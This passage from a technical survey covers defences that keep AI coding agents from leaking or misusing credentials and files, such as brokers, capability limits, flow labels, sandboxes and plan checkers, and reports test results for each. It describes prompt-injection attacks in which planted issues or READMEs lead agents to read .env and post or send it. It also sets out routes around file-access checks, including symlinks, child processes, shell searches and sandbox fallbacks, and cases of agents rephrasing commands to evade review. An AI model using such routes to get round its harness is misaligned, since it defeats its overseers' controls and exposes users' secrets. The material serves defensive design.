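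In a true capability system, a program can pass on a reference only to something it already has a reference to, whereas a token can spread through anything that carries text, including a log, a commit message or a summary. A token's holder usually can't make a version that grants less access to pass on, and its issuer usually can't revoke one person's copy without disabling every copy.

In the take-grant model, permission to read .env works like a right to take whatever the token in it allows, and permission to post in public works like a right to grant it to everyone. The agents that found a planted superuser password in a database table gained the superuser's rights this way. An analyst who draws the graph from file permissions alone will therefore miss some of the most important arrows. Isolated programs have the same problem. Miller and Shapiro show how to connect two untrusted programs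 so that numbers can pass in one direction but references can't pass at all, yet a password encoded as numbers would still get through.

### Credential brokers

A credential broker lets an agent use a secret without being able to copy it. The agent requests an action, and separate, trusted software adds the secret and carries out the action. *Caging the Agents* (2026), a security design for healthcare, describes a simple version in which a small program runs beside each agent, holds all the agent's keys, and adds the right one to each request before forwarding it. Someone who takes control of the agent can send requests to this program but cannot obtain the keys.

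Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026), in *CapSeal*, describe a broker with tighter limits. If Ana's agent needed to restart a web service, it would go through these steps:

1. The agent opens a session with the broker, which relies on the operating system to identify the process that is calling.
2. The agent asks for a handle for a particular kind of request, such as a restart command to one address on one server.
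3. The broker checks its policy and either issues the handle, refuses, or asks for further approval.
4. The agent uses the handle and supplies the contents of the request.
5. The broker checks the session, the expiry time, the number of uses, the destination and the format. It then adds the secret, sends the request and removes any credentials from the reply.

The broker also keeps a log designed to reveal later tampering. The handle works only within its session, so an agent that pasted it into a public comment would not give strangers access.

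Jin and colleagues built a prototype of CapSeal and compared it with two systems that gave the agent its secrets directly. In tests with prompts designed to make the agent reveal a key for a web service, the key leaked in every trial with the other two systems and in none with CapSeal. CapSeal's result was close to inevitable, because an agent can't reveal a key it never received. No system leaked the key for SSH, a protocol for running commands on remote machines. None of the three made an unauthorised request with a credential either, so the tests don't show that CapSeal reduces misuse.

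All the legitimate requests succeeded, and the broker added about 0.15 milliseconds to a typical web request and 0.21 to an SSH command. Jin and colleagues also describe versions for protected areas of a processor and for networked devices, but these are only designs. For the prototype, they assume that the attacker has no administrator access to the machine.

Ganesan's Agent Authenticator goes further by removing the shared secret wherever the service allows it. It is modelled on passkeys, which let a person sign in with a private key that stays on a device. A separate program creates a different key for each service and keeps it in secure hardware. When the agent connects to a service, the harness takes the service's address from the live connection, so the model cannot supply a false one. The program signs a challenge from the service, which then issues a short-lived token that cannot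 be used without that key, even if someone copies it.

Ana would also sign a mandate stating which services the agent may use, which actions it may take, which actions need her fresh approval, and when the mandate expires. If the agent delegates work, the sub-agent's mandate must be a subset of the agent's. For services that don't support the scheme, the program can obtain an ordinary token and keep it from the model.

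Ganesan reports no full implementation or measurements of this design. He judges that it would have blocked three of five known incidents, including the Nx theft of credentials from developers' machines, and contained the other two. Adoption could be slow. In an analysis he cites of 5,205 open-source Model Context Protocol servers, 53% relied on fixed keys or tokens, and only 8.5% used OAuth, a standard for delegating access.

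### The broker as a confused deputy

*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) distinguishes token theft, where an attacker uses the stolen token from elsewhere, from the confused deputy problem, where the authorised agent makes the harmful call. Brokers, which hold powerful credentials and act on agents' requests, are much better at preventing theft. A broker can become a confused deputy itself, because a stranger's text may have influenced the agent making the request. Ganesan accepts that an attacker who controls what the agent reads could still misuse any service the mandate permits.

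The earlier formula for the agent's available actions shows what a broker changes. Let $K^*$ be the credentials that the broker will use for the agent, and $B(k)$ the actions it is willing to perform with credential $k$. If the agent sees no credentials itself, its available actions are

$$A = P \cup \bigcup_{k \in K^*} B(k), \qquad B(k) \subseteq S(k).$$

A broker that forwards every valid request has $B(k) = S(k)$, so the agent can do as much as if it held the credential. At PocketOS, such a broker would have forwarded the deletion to Railway. Crane created the token to add and remove web domains, and a broker that used it only for those operations would have refused the deletion.

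Checking a request's format also does not prevent every leak. If the broker lets Ana's agent send free text to an outside service, that text can contain rows from customers.csv.

### Limiting tools without checking calls

Many agent frameworks (software libraries for building agents) limit an agent by choosing which tools it can call. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, June 2026) calls this capability gating, where "capability" means a tool the developer has made available, not an object capability. Mellafe Zuvic examines the public code of LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex and Stripe's toolkit for payment agents to see whether, by default, ordinary software checks the values in each tool call against a policy before running it, and blocks calls that fail.

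All three frameworks limited the tools, but none made this check by default. They might reject a wrongly formatted account number, but they would accept an attacker's account number if the format was correct. Developers can add their own checks or require a person's approval.

To demonstrate the gap, Mellafe Zuvic wrote a fixed tool call to stand in for a manipulated model's output. The call changed a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain ran it against a simulated payment system, and a companion test with LlamaIndex gave the same result. ScopeGate, a checker introduced in the paper, blocked this call because the account was not on the merchant's approved list. It also blocks unlisted tools, amounts above a ceiling, and calls that lack a required safeguard against accidental repetition. If ScopeGate itself fails, it blocks the call.

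ScopeGate blocked all 48 prepared attempts to evade it. It also blocked all 29 unauthorised calls from an attacking model that had 40 rounds and could see the reasons for each refusal. The prepared attempts had exposed a fault in an earlier version, which accepted a payment whose amount was the special value "not a number". In the main control test, ScopeGate allowed all ten legitimate calls, but that is a small sample. A system that wrongly refused one legitimate call in five would still allow all ten about 11% of the time.

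A companion benchmark estimates how often models attempt unauthorised calls after reading planted text that presents those calls as part of the user's task. The average was 60.3% for 12 cheaper models and 18.9% for 15 flagship models. These are attempts in a simulation, so they don't measure how often real attacks succeed. Each test lasted a single turn, and one author wrote all the attack texts. The audit covers only particular versions of public code and excludes Stripe's hosted server.

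The result supports object capabilities more than the title suggests. A refund tool that accepts any account resembles cp, because the caller supplies a name and the tool has permission to act on every account. A capability-based version would pay one particular merchant and take no account number. ScopeGate keeps the names but checks them against a list of approved ones. This avoids the difficulty Hardy found with a list of forbidden files, since a new account stays off limits until someone approves it. But people must write the policy without using any model's output, and it must stay fixed during the conversation. That is easy when a merchant has one known account, but much harder when an agent discovers what access it needs while repairing a deployment.

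### What capabilities leave open

Capabilities limit what an agent can reach. In the GitHub attack, an agent with a capability for only the public repository could not have read the private ones, regardless of the instructions in the planted issue. But capabilities don't stop an agent from misusing the resources it needs for its task. If the deployment fails on a malformed customer record, Ana's agent may legitimately hold capabilities to read customers.csv and to comment on the public issue. Together, these would let it quote the record in a comment, just as ordinary permissions would.

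An agent can also misuse a granted file without disclosing anything. An agent allowed to edit one deployment script can add a destructive command to it. When the release job runs the script, the command runs with the job's permissions, so the agent's authority extends far beyond editing one file. A narrower capability might allow changes only to the port number. Ana could grant that safely, but only if she already knew the port was the problem.

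A defender of capabilities could answer that they can prevent disclosure if no single program gets both the file and a way to send data out. Miller and Shapiro describe a user who starts an untrusted program with only the references she chooses, so it has no connection to anything else. Ana could have one agent examine customers.csv and return only a line number, while another posts comments and never receives the file. Quarantining a model by giving it no tools applies the same principle. This separation works when a task divides neatly. It covers only communication through the system's official channels, so it doesn't rule out signals such as the timing of a program's actions. If one agent must both read the customer record and explain the failure, something has to check what the explanation contains or what data it was based on.

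### Combining capabilities with flow labels

Zhang (2026), in *Agent libOS*, presents a harness that combines the two approaches. For an operation that sends data out, it requires

$$\text{allowed} = \text{operation check} \wedge \text{flow check}.$$

A request must pass both an operation check and a flow check. The operation check verifies that the agent has a capability for this operation on this resource, and that the operation is within the task's limits and budget. Some operations also need a person's approval, but approval cannot replace a missing capability. The flow check compares the data's labels with what the recipient is cleared to receive, and can also require a minimum level of integrity.

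Suppose Ana's agent has a capability to push code to the company's shared repository, which is not cleared for secrets, and no capability for the production database. The checks would work like this:

| Proposed action | Operation check | Flow check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push the repair after reading only the README | Pass | Pass | Allowed |
| Push the repair after reading .env | Pass | Fail | Blocked |
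| Send a harmless command to the database | Fail | Pass | Blocked |
| Push a faulty repair based only on trusted files | Pass | Pass | Allowed |

The second row follows Zhang's treatment of Git, the program most developers use to store and share code. Permission to use a repository does not by itself allow the agent to push secrets. The agent can push only to destinations already in the repository's settings, so it cannot supply a new web address.

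If the policy permits exceptions for a recipient, a person can release one specific payload to that recipient once. The original data keeps its label, and a release cannot make untrusted data count as trusted. So if pushes required trusted data, Ana could not use a release to approve a push that drew on the outsider's issue. Labels also accumulate, as they do in FIDES.

In 33 scripted tasks, Agent libOS carried out all 119 effects that the tests allowed and no unauthorised ones. With a simple wrapper around the tools, 20 of 29 effects were unauthorised. When Zhang removed the separation between agents' memory areas, two unauthorised effects occurred, and when he removed the narrowing of rights passed to child agents, one occurred. He did not test a version without flow labels, so the results don't show how much the labels add to the capabilities. Scripts also replaced a model's decisions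 in these tasks. In a separate test, a real model completed all 12 runs safely and successfully, but these covered only four kinds of task and one model configuration.

Neither check can catch the case in the table's fourth row, because the agent has permission to push and has read nothing secret or untrusted. Zhang doesn't claim to prevent every harmful action, to control what a recipient does with data, or to replace a sandbox. A sandbox is still very important for coding agents, because if Ana also lets her agent run an ordinary script, the script can start Git with her account's full permissions and push the code without going through either check.

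## File-access limits in current agent software

File reads can bypass a harness's checks, just as a Git push from a script can. If a rule stops one tool from opening .env, the agent may still get the file's text through another tool or a program it starts.

### Six places to stop a read

A limit on reading can apply at several points between the model and the data. The table uses Ana's .env file as its example. The gateway in the fourth row is software that relays an agent's calls to outside tools and can refuse them.

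| Where the limit applies | What it can do about .env | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to the model | Ask the agent not to open the file | A model that ignores or misreads the instruction |
| File tool | Refuse a request for that path | Shell commands and other programs |
| Shell filter | Refuse a command that names the file | Commands that reach the file without naming it |
| Gateway | Refuse a call to a connected tool that would return the file | Anything the agent reads straight from the disk |
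| Operating-system sandbox | Refuse to open the file for a confined process | Processes that run outside the sandbox |
| Remote service | Refuse the token, or limit what it permits | The read itself, since the file is on Ana's laptop |

If a remote service stores the document, as GitHub does with a private repository, the service can refuse the read too.

An instruction is the weakest of these limits because only the model applies it. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, text in a prompt or in CLAUDE.md affects what the model tries to do, but the harness enforces the permission rules.

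### Every route to the file

Complete mediation is the requirement that every access to a protected resource pass through a working check. Silva, Carvalho and Feitosa, in *Beyond Guardrails*, take the principle from a 1975 paper by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder on protecting information in computer systems. If $\Pi(r)$ is the set of routes by which an agent can get the contents of resource $r$, and $C$ is the set of routes on which a check applies, complete mediation requires

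$$\Pi(r) \subseteq C.$$

A single route outside $C$ is enough for the agent to get the contents, however strict the checks are on the others.

Suppose Ana's harness blocks the file tool from opening .env. The agent might still use the shell to search the whole project for the name of a setting, which would print the matching line from .env. It might also open a symbolic link, a file name that stands for another path. In an example from UT Austin's lecture slides on agent permissions, a link inside a project folder leads to payroll data outside it. A check of the name alone would allow the read, so the harness has to follow the link before it decides.

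A child process (a program that another program starts) can also open the file. Ana's test suite probably loads .env on every run because the software needs its settings, and a failing test may print them. The command that starts the tests doesn't include the file's name. Finally, Unix-like systems check permission when a process opens a file, not each time it reads from it, so a program that opened .env before Ana changed the file's permissions can keep reading it through its existing handle. All of these routes can expose the file without an attacker being involved.

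In Claude Code, a rule that allows a read through a symbolic link must match both the requested path and the file it leads to, while a rule that forbids the read applies if it matches either. When a tool then opens the file, it checks that the path still leads to the location the harness approved, because someone could have redirected the link after the approval.

### Fewer tools, same access

Silva and colleagues tested whether giving an agent fewer tools protects a file. They ran a 9-billion-parameter model in a local agent system under three profiles. The permissive profile offered all the tools. The restricted profile removed selected tools for running commands, writing files and using the web. The hardened profile changed the underlying system so that only the administrator's account could read the protected file and the tested network paths could not reach the attacker's server.

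The protected file held an invented secret and was outside the agent's workspace. In the main experiment, a README told the agent to read the secret and send it to a server the researchers controlled. They also tried the same operations in each profile's environment without going through the agent.

| Profile | Direct attempts that read the secret | Agent runs that tried to read it | Agent runs that obtained it |
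|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | 3 of 3 | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Restricted tools | 3 of 3 | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Hardened | 0 of 3 | 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The file's own permissions reduced how often the agent got the secret, even though the agent tried to read the file more often in the hardened profile. Removing tools made no difference. The agent completed its legitimate task in 8 of 10 hardened runs, compared with 5 of 10 under each of the other profiles, so the protection did not obviously interfere with that task.

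The samples are very small. A result of 6 in 10 is compatible with a true rate between 31% and 83%, and 0 in 10 with a rate as high as 28%. In a separate set of two trials, the agent under the restricted profile failed to read the secret both times, so a shorter test could also have misled the researchers.

No run in the main experiment delivered the exact secret to the server, though one permissive run did in a later repetition. Under the restricted profile, five agent runs attempted a network operation and none reached the server, although direct attempts from the same environment always did. It is unclear from the records whether a policy stopped the agent or the agent wrote a faulty request. A developer who counted only successful thefts might have credited the restricted profile with protection it didn't provide.

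### Who has to take part

In *AuthorityLens*, Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026) compare whole configurations of agent software. They examined 13 configurations of Codex, Gemini CLI (Google's coding agent) and OpenCode (an open-source one) against 599 outcomes, such as reading a credentials file or deleting a file outside the workspace. For each outcome, they used the source code and controlled experiments to find the smallest group of participants (the agent, the user or a second model that reviews requests) that could cause it.

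Let $X$ be the full list, $X_C$ the outcomes that are possible under configuration $C$, and $m_C(x)$ the size of the smallest group that can produce outcome $x$. Two numbers then describe the configuration:

$$v_C = \frac{|X_C|}{|X|}, \qquad \bar m_C = \frac{1}{|X_C|}\sum_{x \in X_C} m_C(x).$$

The first is the share of outcomes the system can produce at all. The second is the average number of participants each one needs.

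In Codex, the two modes that ask for approval made 597 of the 599 outcomes possible, and Full Access made all 599 possible. The modes differ much more in who has to take part. With approvals on, 279 outcomes needed a reviewer as well as the agent, which gives

$$\bar m = \frac{318 \times 1 + 279 \times 2}{597} \approx 1.47.$$

Under Full Access the agent could produce every outcome alone, so the average was exactly 1.

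OpenCode's Plan mode restricts the main agent's built-in editing tool, but Chen and colleagues found that it still allowed the same 537 outcomes as the ordinary Build mode, each achievable by a single participant. This was because the agent still had a shell and could delegate work to other agents that had one. Gemini CLI's Plan mode removes the shell, which reduced the possible outcomes from 552 to 76.

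Most of the 76 outcomes that remained in Gemini's Plan mode involved reading. One of its sub-agents can reach only outcomes that the built-in reading tools provide, and that sub-agent's score implies that these made up at least 69 of the 76. A planning mode can therefore prevent nearly all changes and still put a password or a customer list into the context.

Agents that Codex starts to help with a task receive the same permissions as the main agent, so each can produce the same outcomes independently, and adding them does not add a check. Gemini's optional model reviewer did add a check, raising the average number of participants in the default mode from 1.86 to 2.84 without changing the number of possible outcomes.

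The study also distinguishes request checks, which examine a command before it runs, from boundaries such as sandboxes, which limit what any running program can reach. Chen and colleagues found that in both Codex and OpenCode an agent could get around some request checks by carrying out the same operation in a form or by a route that the check did not recognise. In Codex, this let the agent delete files inside the workspace without review, but the sandbox still protected files outside it. OpenCode has no sandbox around shell commands, so the agent could also delete files outside the workspace. The researchers reported the problems privately to both projects on 25 September 2026 and note that this does not mean the maintainers have confirmed them.

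These figures show what is possible in particular versions, not how likely or harmful it is. Reading a production password counts the same as any other outcome. A reviewer who approves everything also counts as a full participant, although Chen and colleagues acknowledge that people accept most permission requests. The researchers may have missed some routes, so the software may be able to do more than they found. They did not test Claude Code or GitHub Copilot CLI.

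### Defaults in Claude Code and Codex

Coding agents differ in which limits are on by default. The table covers local use of Claude Code, as Anthropic described it in October and November 2026, and Codex, as OpenAI described it in May and June 2026.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Files it can read without asking | Those in the folder where the user starts it | Those in the working directory |
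| Secret files | The user adds rules to exclude them | The user can set up a profile that limits reads |
| Operating-system sandbox for commands | Off | On |
| Network access for commands | Subject to approval | Off |
| Approvals | A second model reviews riskier actions | The agent asks before it crosses the sandbox boundary |

Anthropic's Claude Code starts interactive terminal sessions and VS Code sessions in auto mode, in which a second model does the reviewing. In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before its file tools read anything outside the starting folder. In either mode, it runs without asking a built-in set of shell commands that it classes as read-only, including ones that print and search files. A separate setting restricts those commands outside the project.

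Ana's .env is inside her project, so by default neither agent needs her permission to open it. In Claude Code, she could add a deny rule for the file, which would cover the built-in file tools and any shell command that Claude Code recognises as opening the named file. According to Anthropic, the rule would not cover a folder search that doesn't name the file, or a script that opens it. A .claudeignore file has no effect, though a user might reasonably expect it to hide the files it lists.

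To close those gaps, Anthropic recommends its sandbox, which applies to shell commands and every process they start. Anthropic warns that the sandbox doesn't cover the file tools, local MCP servers, or hooks (commands that a user sets the harness to run at certain points). If Ana blocks .env only in the sandbox's settings, the file tool can still open it. If she writes a deny rule and turns the sandbox on, Claude Code applies the rule to both the file tool and sandboxed commands. Her test suite then can't load its settings from .env when the agent runs the tests. She could exempt the test command from the sandbox, but then the tests could print the token again.

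The University of Vermont recommends that administrators set deny rules for paths that Claude Code should never touch. It calls these rules "absolute" because users cannot override them, but without the sandbox a script could still read those paths.

Claude Code's sandbox does little to protect secrets until someone lists them as off limits. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* (June 2026 version) states that sandboxed commands can read the entire computer, including SSH keys and the Amazon cloud credentials file, except for certain denied directories. By default, the sandbox mainly restricts writing and network access, and Claude Code asks for approval the first time a command needs a new internet domain. Anthropic argues that a sandbox needs both file and network restrictions, because an agent under an attacker's influence could otherwise send out the SSH keys it reads. When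 commands can read this much, protection depends on the list of approved domains. A domain that a user approved for installing software could also receive a secret if it accepts uploads.

Commands can also run outside the sandbox. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it by default. If a command fails inside the sandbox, the agent may ask to run it outside, and in auto mode the second model decides whether to allow that. An existing rule that allows the command also allows the retry. An administrator can switch off both fallbacks.

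Codex has stricter defaults. OpenAI describes a sandbox enforced by the operating system, with network access off by default. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* specifies that commands may write only in the active workspace. These defaults cover writing and network access, so it is safer to assume that commands can read files elsewhere on the machine unless a rule forbids it. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes profiles that can set such a rule. When Codex needs to go beyond the sandbox's limits, it asks for approval, and the user can have a separate agent review the request instead. OpenAI says this changes only the reviewer and does not widen Codex's access.

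With the network off, a command from Ana's agent couldn't contact the production database with the token in .env or send customers.csv to a stranger. But if OpenAI hosts the model, it would still receive the text of any file the agent reads. Ana would also have to allow a connection eventually, because repairing a deployment requires one.

Both companies withhold some credentials from the agent when it runs on their servers. Codex makes secrets available while it sets up the environment and removes them before the agent starts work. Claude Code keeps the user's GitHub credential outside the virtual machine and has a proxy add it to requests, as a credential broker does. Codex's method leaves the agent no secret to leak or misuse, but it doesn't help if the agent needs the secret for the repair.

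### Flow labels in released software

The limits described so far determine whether an agent may read a file. Microsoft's FIDES also tracks the text after the agent reads it. Microsoft announced in *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (May 2026) that FIDES was available in Agent Framework, its library for building agents. The feature is experimental, and developers have to turn it on.

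Microsoft's example is an agent that sorts GitHub issues. A stranger's issue contains a bug report, followed by an instruction to read .env and post its contents as a reply. The system handles this as follows:

1. The tool that reads issues labels the text untrusted and public.
2. The model follows the instruction and opens .env. The harness allows this, but the file tool labels the result private.
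3. The model tries to post the contents. The comment tool accepts only public data, so the harness blocks the call or asks a person.

If the instruction had been to overwrite a file, the writing tool would have blocked the write because the context was untrusted. Microsoft shows this version with the issue's text in the planner's context, but by default the library hides untrusted results in variables, so the instruction would not reach the planner.

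The labels depend on developers marking each source. The system treats a tool without labels as trusted and public, which Microsoft lists as a limitation. If the developer added a shell tool and forgot to label it, the agent could print .env through the shell, and the secret would enter the context as public text that the comment tool accepts. Labelling therefore needs complete mediation, as blocking does. Microsoft is considering a stricter default that would treat text from an unlabelled tool as untrusted. That would protect integrity, but the secret would still be marked public.

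GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent for the terminal, has an experimental version of the same tracking, but users must enable it. It enforces policies for selected tools from GitHub's MCP server. Microsoft says it doesn't yet cover all tools or support other MCP servers. GitHub's server returns labels only if the user's configuration requests them.

### Private repositories as trusted sources

GitHub's server labels files and issues as public and untrusted if they come from a public repository, and as private and trusted if they come from a private one. These labels are enough for a policy to stop the 2025 attack in which a public issue led an agent to publish private files. Reading the issue makes the agent's context untrusted, reading the private files makes it private, and the policy forbids public posts from a context that is both.

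Treating private repositories as trusted means assuming that confidential content also has integrity. This is sensible insofar as strangers can't write directly to a private repository, but the people who can often bring in material from elsewhere, such as a software library with its own README. A company might also have a program that files customers' emails as issues in a private repository. Anyone could then plant an instruction by emailing the company, and the server would label it trusted.

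An agent acting alone could even cause untrusted text to be labeled as trusted. Suppose it reads an outsider's public issue and copies a passage into a notes file in a private repository. When a later session fetches the notes, the server labels them by repository, so the outsider's words come back as trusted without anyone deciding to endorse them. In the research version of FIDES, data that a tool writes keeps a label reflecting what influenced it, but a label based only on the repository loses that history. A policy could refuse to write to private repositories from an untrusted context, but it would also stop an agent from fixing private code in response to a bug report from a member of the public.

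The confidentiality half of the rule is also coarse, because "private" doesn't specify who may read the data. Microsoft notes that tasks confined to private repositories run without interruption, so Ana's agent could copy text from a repository that only she and Ben can open into one that the whole company can read. A label that listed the permitted readers would let the system detect this.

### Gateways and local files

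A gateway can add labels for services that don't supply their own. Microsoft has published an experimental gateway that can handle reader lists. For each tool, someone has to define the format of its results, write a function that computes their labels, and write or choose a policy.

*Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026), a master's thesis at Brown University, proposes a simpler gateway called SAMOS, which labels the tools instead of the data. Each tool gets a high or low confidentiality label for what it reads and another for where it writes. Optional entries list the folders, network addresses, programs and other resources the tool may use. A session starts at low confidentiality unless the user specifies otherwise, and the gateway updates the session's level after each call.

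Ntousakis tested the design on the GitHub attack. The agent reads the public issues, which marks the session as public. The planted text then leads it to request a private repository, and the gateway refuses because a public session may not read private data. This stops the attack earlier than Microsoft's policy does, before any private text reaches the model. It would also stop an uncompromised agent that starts from a public bug report and needs private code to fix the bug. SAMOS doesn't track integrity, so a maintainer's public README restricts the session just as much as a stranger's issue.

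The same GitHub tool can read both public and private repositories, so a single fixed label doesn't fit it. Ntousakis suggests changing the tool to report whether each repository is public or private, or splitting it into two tools. The second option relies on the planner to choose the right tool. The thesis reports only this case study and no benchmark, so it doesn't measure how many attacks the design misses, how many tasks it causes to fail or how much time it adds. People must write the labels by hand, and the design assumes that the tools behave as described.

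A gateway can only check calls that pass through it, and agents usually read local files with built-in tools that don't. With SAMOS in place, Ana's agent could leak customers.csv like this:

1. The agent opens customers.csv with its own file tool. The gateway receives no call.
2. The session stays at low confidentiality.
3. The agent asks a connected tool to post a public comment that quotes two rows.
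4. The gateway finds a low session writing to a low destination and allows the call.

The gateway receives the comment's text, so it could scan for what looks like customer records, but it has no information about where the text came from. Labels from GitHub's server also don't identify text from local files, unless the harness labels local reads too. Microsoft's design allows this, because the harness keeps the context's label and can apply it to file and shell tools. The experimental version in Copilot CLI doesn't do this yet.

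Ana could set SAMOS to treat the session as highly confidential from the start, but a policy that protects customers.csv would then block every public comment, including harmless ones. She could instead use a sandbox to block all local programs from opening customers.csv and make the file available only through a labelled tool behind the gateway. Every read of the file would then go through the gateway, but programs that normally open it from the disk, such as her tests, would stop working.

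## Safeguards for agents that choose what to read as they work

Ana can't list in advance the files her agent will need, because nobody knows what broke the deployment until someone reads the log, and the cause may be in a script, a setting or a customer's record. If she lets the agent open everything in the project, it can read .env and customers.csv even when the repair involves neither, but if she allows only the deployment scripts, it can't find a fault in the data. The agent has to read files to learn which ones it needs, and each read may change which of its later actions are safe.

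A read can widen what the agent is able to do, for example by putting a token in its context. Under policies like those in FIDES, the same read can only narrow what the agent is allowed to do. Let $A(\ell)$ be the set of actions that a policy allows in a context with label $\ell$. When the agent reads an item $x$,

$$A(\ell(c_t) \sqcup \ell(x)) \subseteq A(\ell(c_t)).$$

Once a read has cost the agent an action, no further reading brings the action back.

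### Two reading orders

Suppose a malformed record in customers.csv caused the failure and the outsider's issue describes the symptoms. The agent can edit a deployment script, push to production or post a public comment, under these rules:

- It may always edit the script on Ana's laptop, and the edited file takes the label of the context.
- It may push only from a trusted context, and only if everyone who can read the production code may also read the context. Here, those people are Ana and Ben.
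- It may post a public comment only if everyone may read the context.

The table shows which actions remain after each read.

| | Issue before customers.csv | customers.csv before issue |
|---|---|---|
| After the README | Edit, push, comment | Edit, push, comment |
| After the next file | Edit, comment | Edit, push |
| After both files | Edit | Edit |

Both orders end with the same label, but each lets the agent do a different part of the work, and neither lets it do both parts in a single context. If it reads the issue first, it can ask the outsider for details, but it can no longer push without Ana's approval. If it reads customers.csv first, it can repair the script and push, but it can't answer the issue afterwards.

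If opening a file would block an action, the agent should finish the action first. To do this, it needs to know the file's label before it reads the contents.

### Names before contents

A harness can show an agent a file's label, owner, type and size, and let it decide whether the contents are worth the restrictions that follow from reading the file. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach in FlowSeal, a system that protects private records. The agent can list each protected record's number, category and owner without receiving its text.

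Such a list can be confidential too. In the researchers' main example, an agent holds a man's diagnosis of depression. A listing that puts his name next to the category "mental health" would reveal much of the secret. A folder name can similarly reveal a planned takeover, so a listing needs its own label.

File and folder names can also carry attacks, because anyone who can name a file can put a short instruction in the name. A web page that plants a file in a Downloads folder, for example, could choose its name. Tsai and Bagdasarian note in *Contextual Agent Security* that even an email address is long enough to contain instructions, yet their prototype treats file and folder names as trusted.

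SPA, the system that checks a whole plan before running it, avoids this for results it has saved from earlier requests. Its planner describes each result when it plans the step that will produce it, so an outsider's text never influences the description. This doesn't help with files the agent has never opened. For those, a harness could show numbers in place of names that outsiders may have chosen, but the agent would lose a useful clue about where to look.

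### Granting access for a purpose

Once the agent has chosen a file, the harness could open only that file and pass it a handle. Someone still has to decide which requests to grant. Conseca, the framework that Tsai and Bagdasarian propose for task-specific policies, has a language model make most of that decision before the work begins:

1. The developer specifies which information is trusted, such as the user's name, the date and the folder structure.
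2. A language model receives the user's request, the trusted information, descriptions of the tools and some sample policies. For each tool, it writes whether the agent may use it, what limits apply to the arguments, and a reason in plain language.
3. The user may review the policy.
4. When the agent proposes a call, ordinary code compares it with the policy. The code either runs the call or returns the reason for refusing it.

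The model that writes the policy never receives the contents of emails or files, so an instruction planted in them can't loosen the policy. This guarantee depends on the user's request, the trusted information, the policy model, the enforcement code and the developer's integration work.

The researchers tested Conseca on 20 email and file tasks, such as removing duplicate files and emailing a list of them. The agent ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the completion figures are averages over five trials. The researchers also planted an email with a request for the agent to forward all messages about urgent security vulnerabilities.

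| Policy | Tasks completed, out of 20 | Blocked inappropriate forwarding |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | No |
| Fixed, allows everything except deletion | 12.2 | No |
| Fixed, forbids all changes | 0.0 | Yes |
| Conseca | 12.0 | Yes |

The two fixed policies reproduce Ana's dilemma, since the broad one allowed the attack and the narrow one made every task impossible. Conseca did nearly as well on the tasks as the broad policy, but it blocked the forwarding unless the user had told the agent to perform the tasks contained in urgent emails. However, the security test used only one planted email. Conseca also refused some harmless steps, such as creating an empty file before writing a summary, and the simple agent didn't find another way to proceed.

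A generated policy can also allow more than it appears to. In an example from Tsai and Bagdasarian's slides, the user wants the agent to forward emails about urgent vulnerabilities to the engineer on call. The policy allows messages to any work.com address if the subject contains "urgent", so any colleague could receive them. As printed, the pattern doesn't require the address to end after work.com, so it would also accept an address at work.com.example.net. A user who read only the sensible-sounding reason attached to the rule would probably miss both problems.

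For Ana's repair, the policy might forbid access to customers.csv because nothing in her short request suggests the file matters. If the log showed that it did, the harness could generate a new policy. But if the policy model received the log or the issue, a stranger's text could influence the rules. One of the open questions listed in the slides is when a policy should change.

Before inspecting hidden text, Prudentia, the agent from Kolluri and colleagues, must give a reason and list the tool calls it plans to make afterwards. The reason alone is weak protection, because a model under an outsider's influence can give a false one. The list is more useful, because a harness could compare it with the label the context would have after the read. If Ana's agent asked to open the issue and listed a push among its planned calls, the harness could warn it that the read would block the push.

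### Isolating the reader

Ana's agent could have a quarantined model read the issue in its place and return one of four fault types: a wrong setting, a missing library, a script error or a malformed record. The answer carries at most $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. Suppose the policy lets an untrusted answer of this type influence a push, and the agent still reads customers.csv directly. The agent may then take the following actions.

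| | Issue before customers.csv | customers.csv before issue |
|---|---|---|
| After the README | Edit, push, comment | Edit, push, comment |
| After the next file | Edit, push, comment | Edit, push |
| After both files | Edit, push | Edit, push |

The agent can now push the repair whether it reads the issue or customers.csv first. If it starts with the issue, it can also post a comment before opening customers.csv. Under a strict policy that accepts no untrusted answers, the quarantined model doesn't change the permitted actions from those in the earlier table.

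A quarantined model could read customers.csv too. Its answer would be restricted to Ana and Ben, as the file is, so the agent could comment publicly only if someone declassified the two bits. The agent would also have to repair the fault without seeing the faulty record, which might be possible if the script only needs to skip malformed records.

The outsider can still influence which fault type the model returns. A safer policy would let the agent use the answer to choose where to look next, but require evidence from a trusted source, such as the deployment log, before the agent changes anything.

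### SPA: planning before any reading

SPA extends this isolation to everything the agent reads. For each request, it works as follows:

1. The planner receives the request, a list of tools and descriptions of saved results. It doesn't receive the results themselves.
2. It writes one complete plan in a small language, which can retrieve a saved result, call a tool, question a quarantined model, show something to the user, branch or repeat steps.
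3. A checker follows the confidentiality and integrity labels through every step and branch. It rejects the plan if any step could break a policy.
4. An interpreter carries out the plan exactly as written.
5. SPA saves each result with its label and the planner's description.

SPA gives the planner only one attempt and reports failure if the checker rejects the plan. This prevents the agent from trying one plan after another until the checker accepts one, but it also means that an ordinary mistake in the plan ends the task.

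SPA's security argument requires the user's request, the labels and policies, the checker and the interpreter to be trustworthy, but not the outside tools. However, in SPA's normal mode the planner reads the tools' descriptions, so a malicious description could influence the plan. An optional mode hides the descriptions from the planner and matches the plan to real tools afterwards.

*SPA* reports tests with GPT-5.4-nano on the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, the benchmark also used for FIDES, and on a new version called AgentDojo-MQ. AgentDojo-MQ splits each task into two to five requests, so that later requests depend on earlier results. The table gives results for the normal mode, and the completion rates come from runs without an attack.

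| | Without label checks | With label checks |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, tasks completed | 53.0% | 29.0% |
| AgentDojo, successful attacks | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo-MQ, tasks completed | 62.5% | 35.3% |
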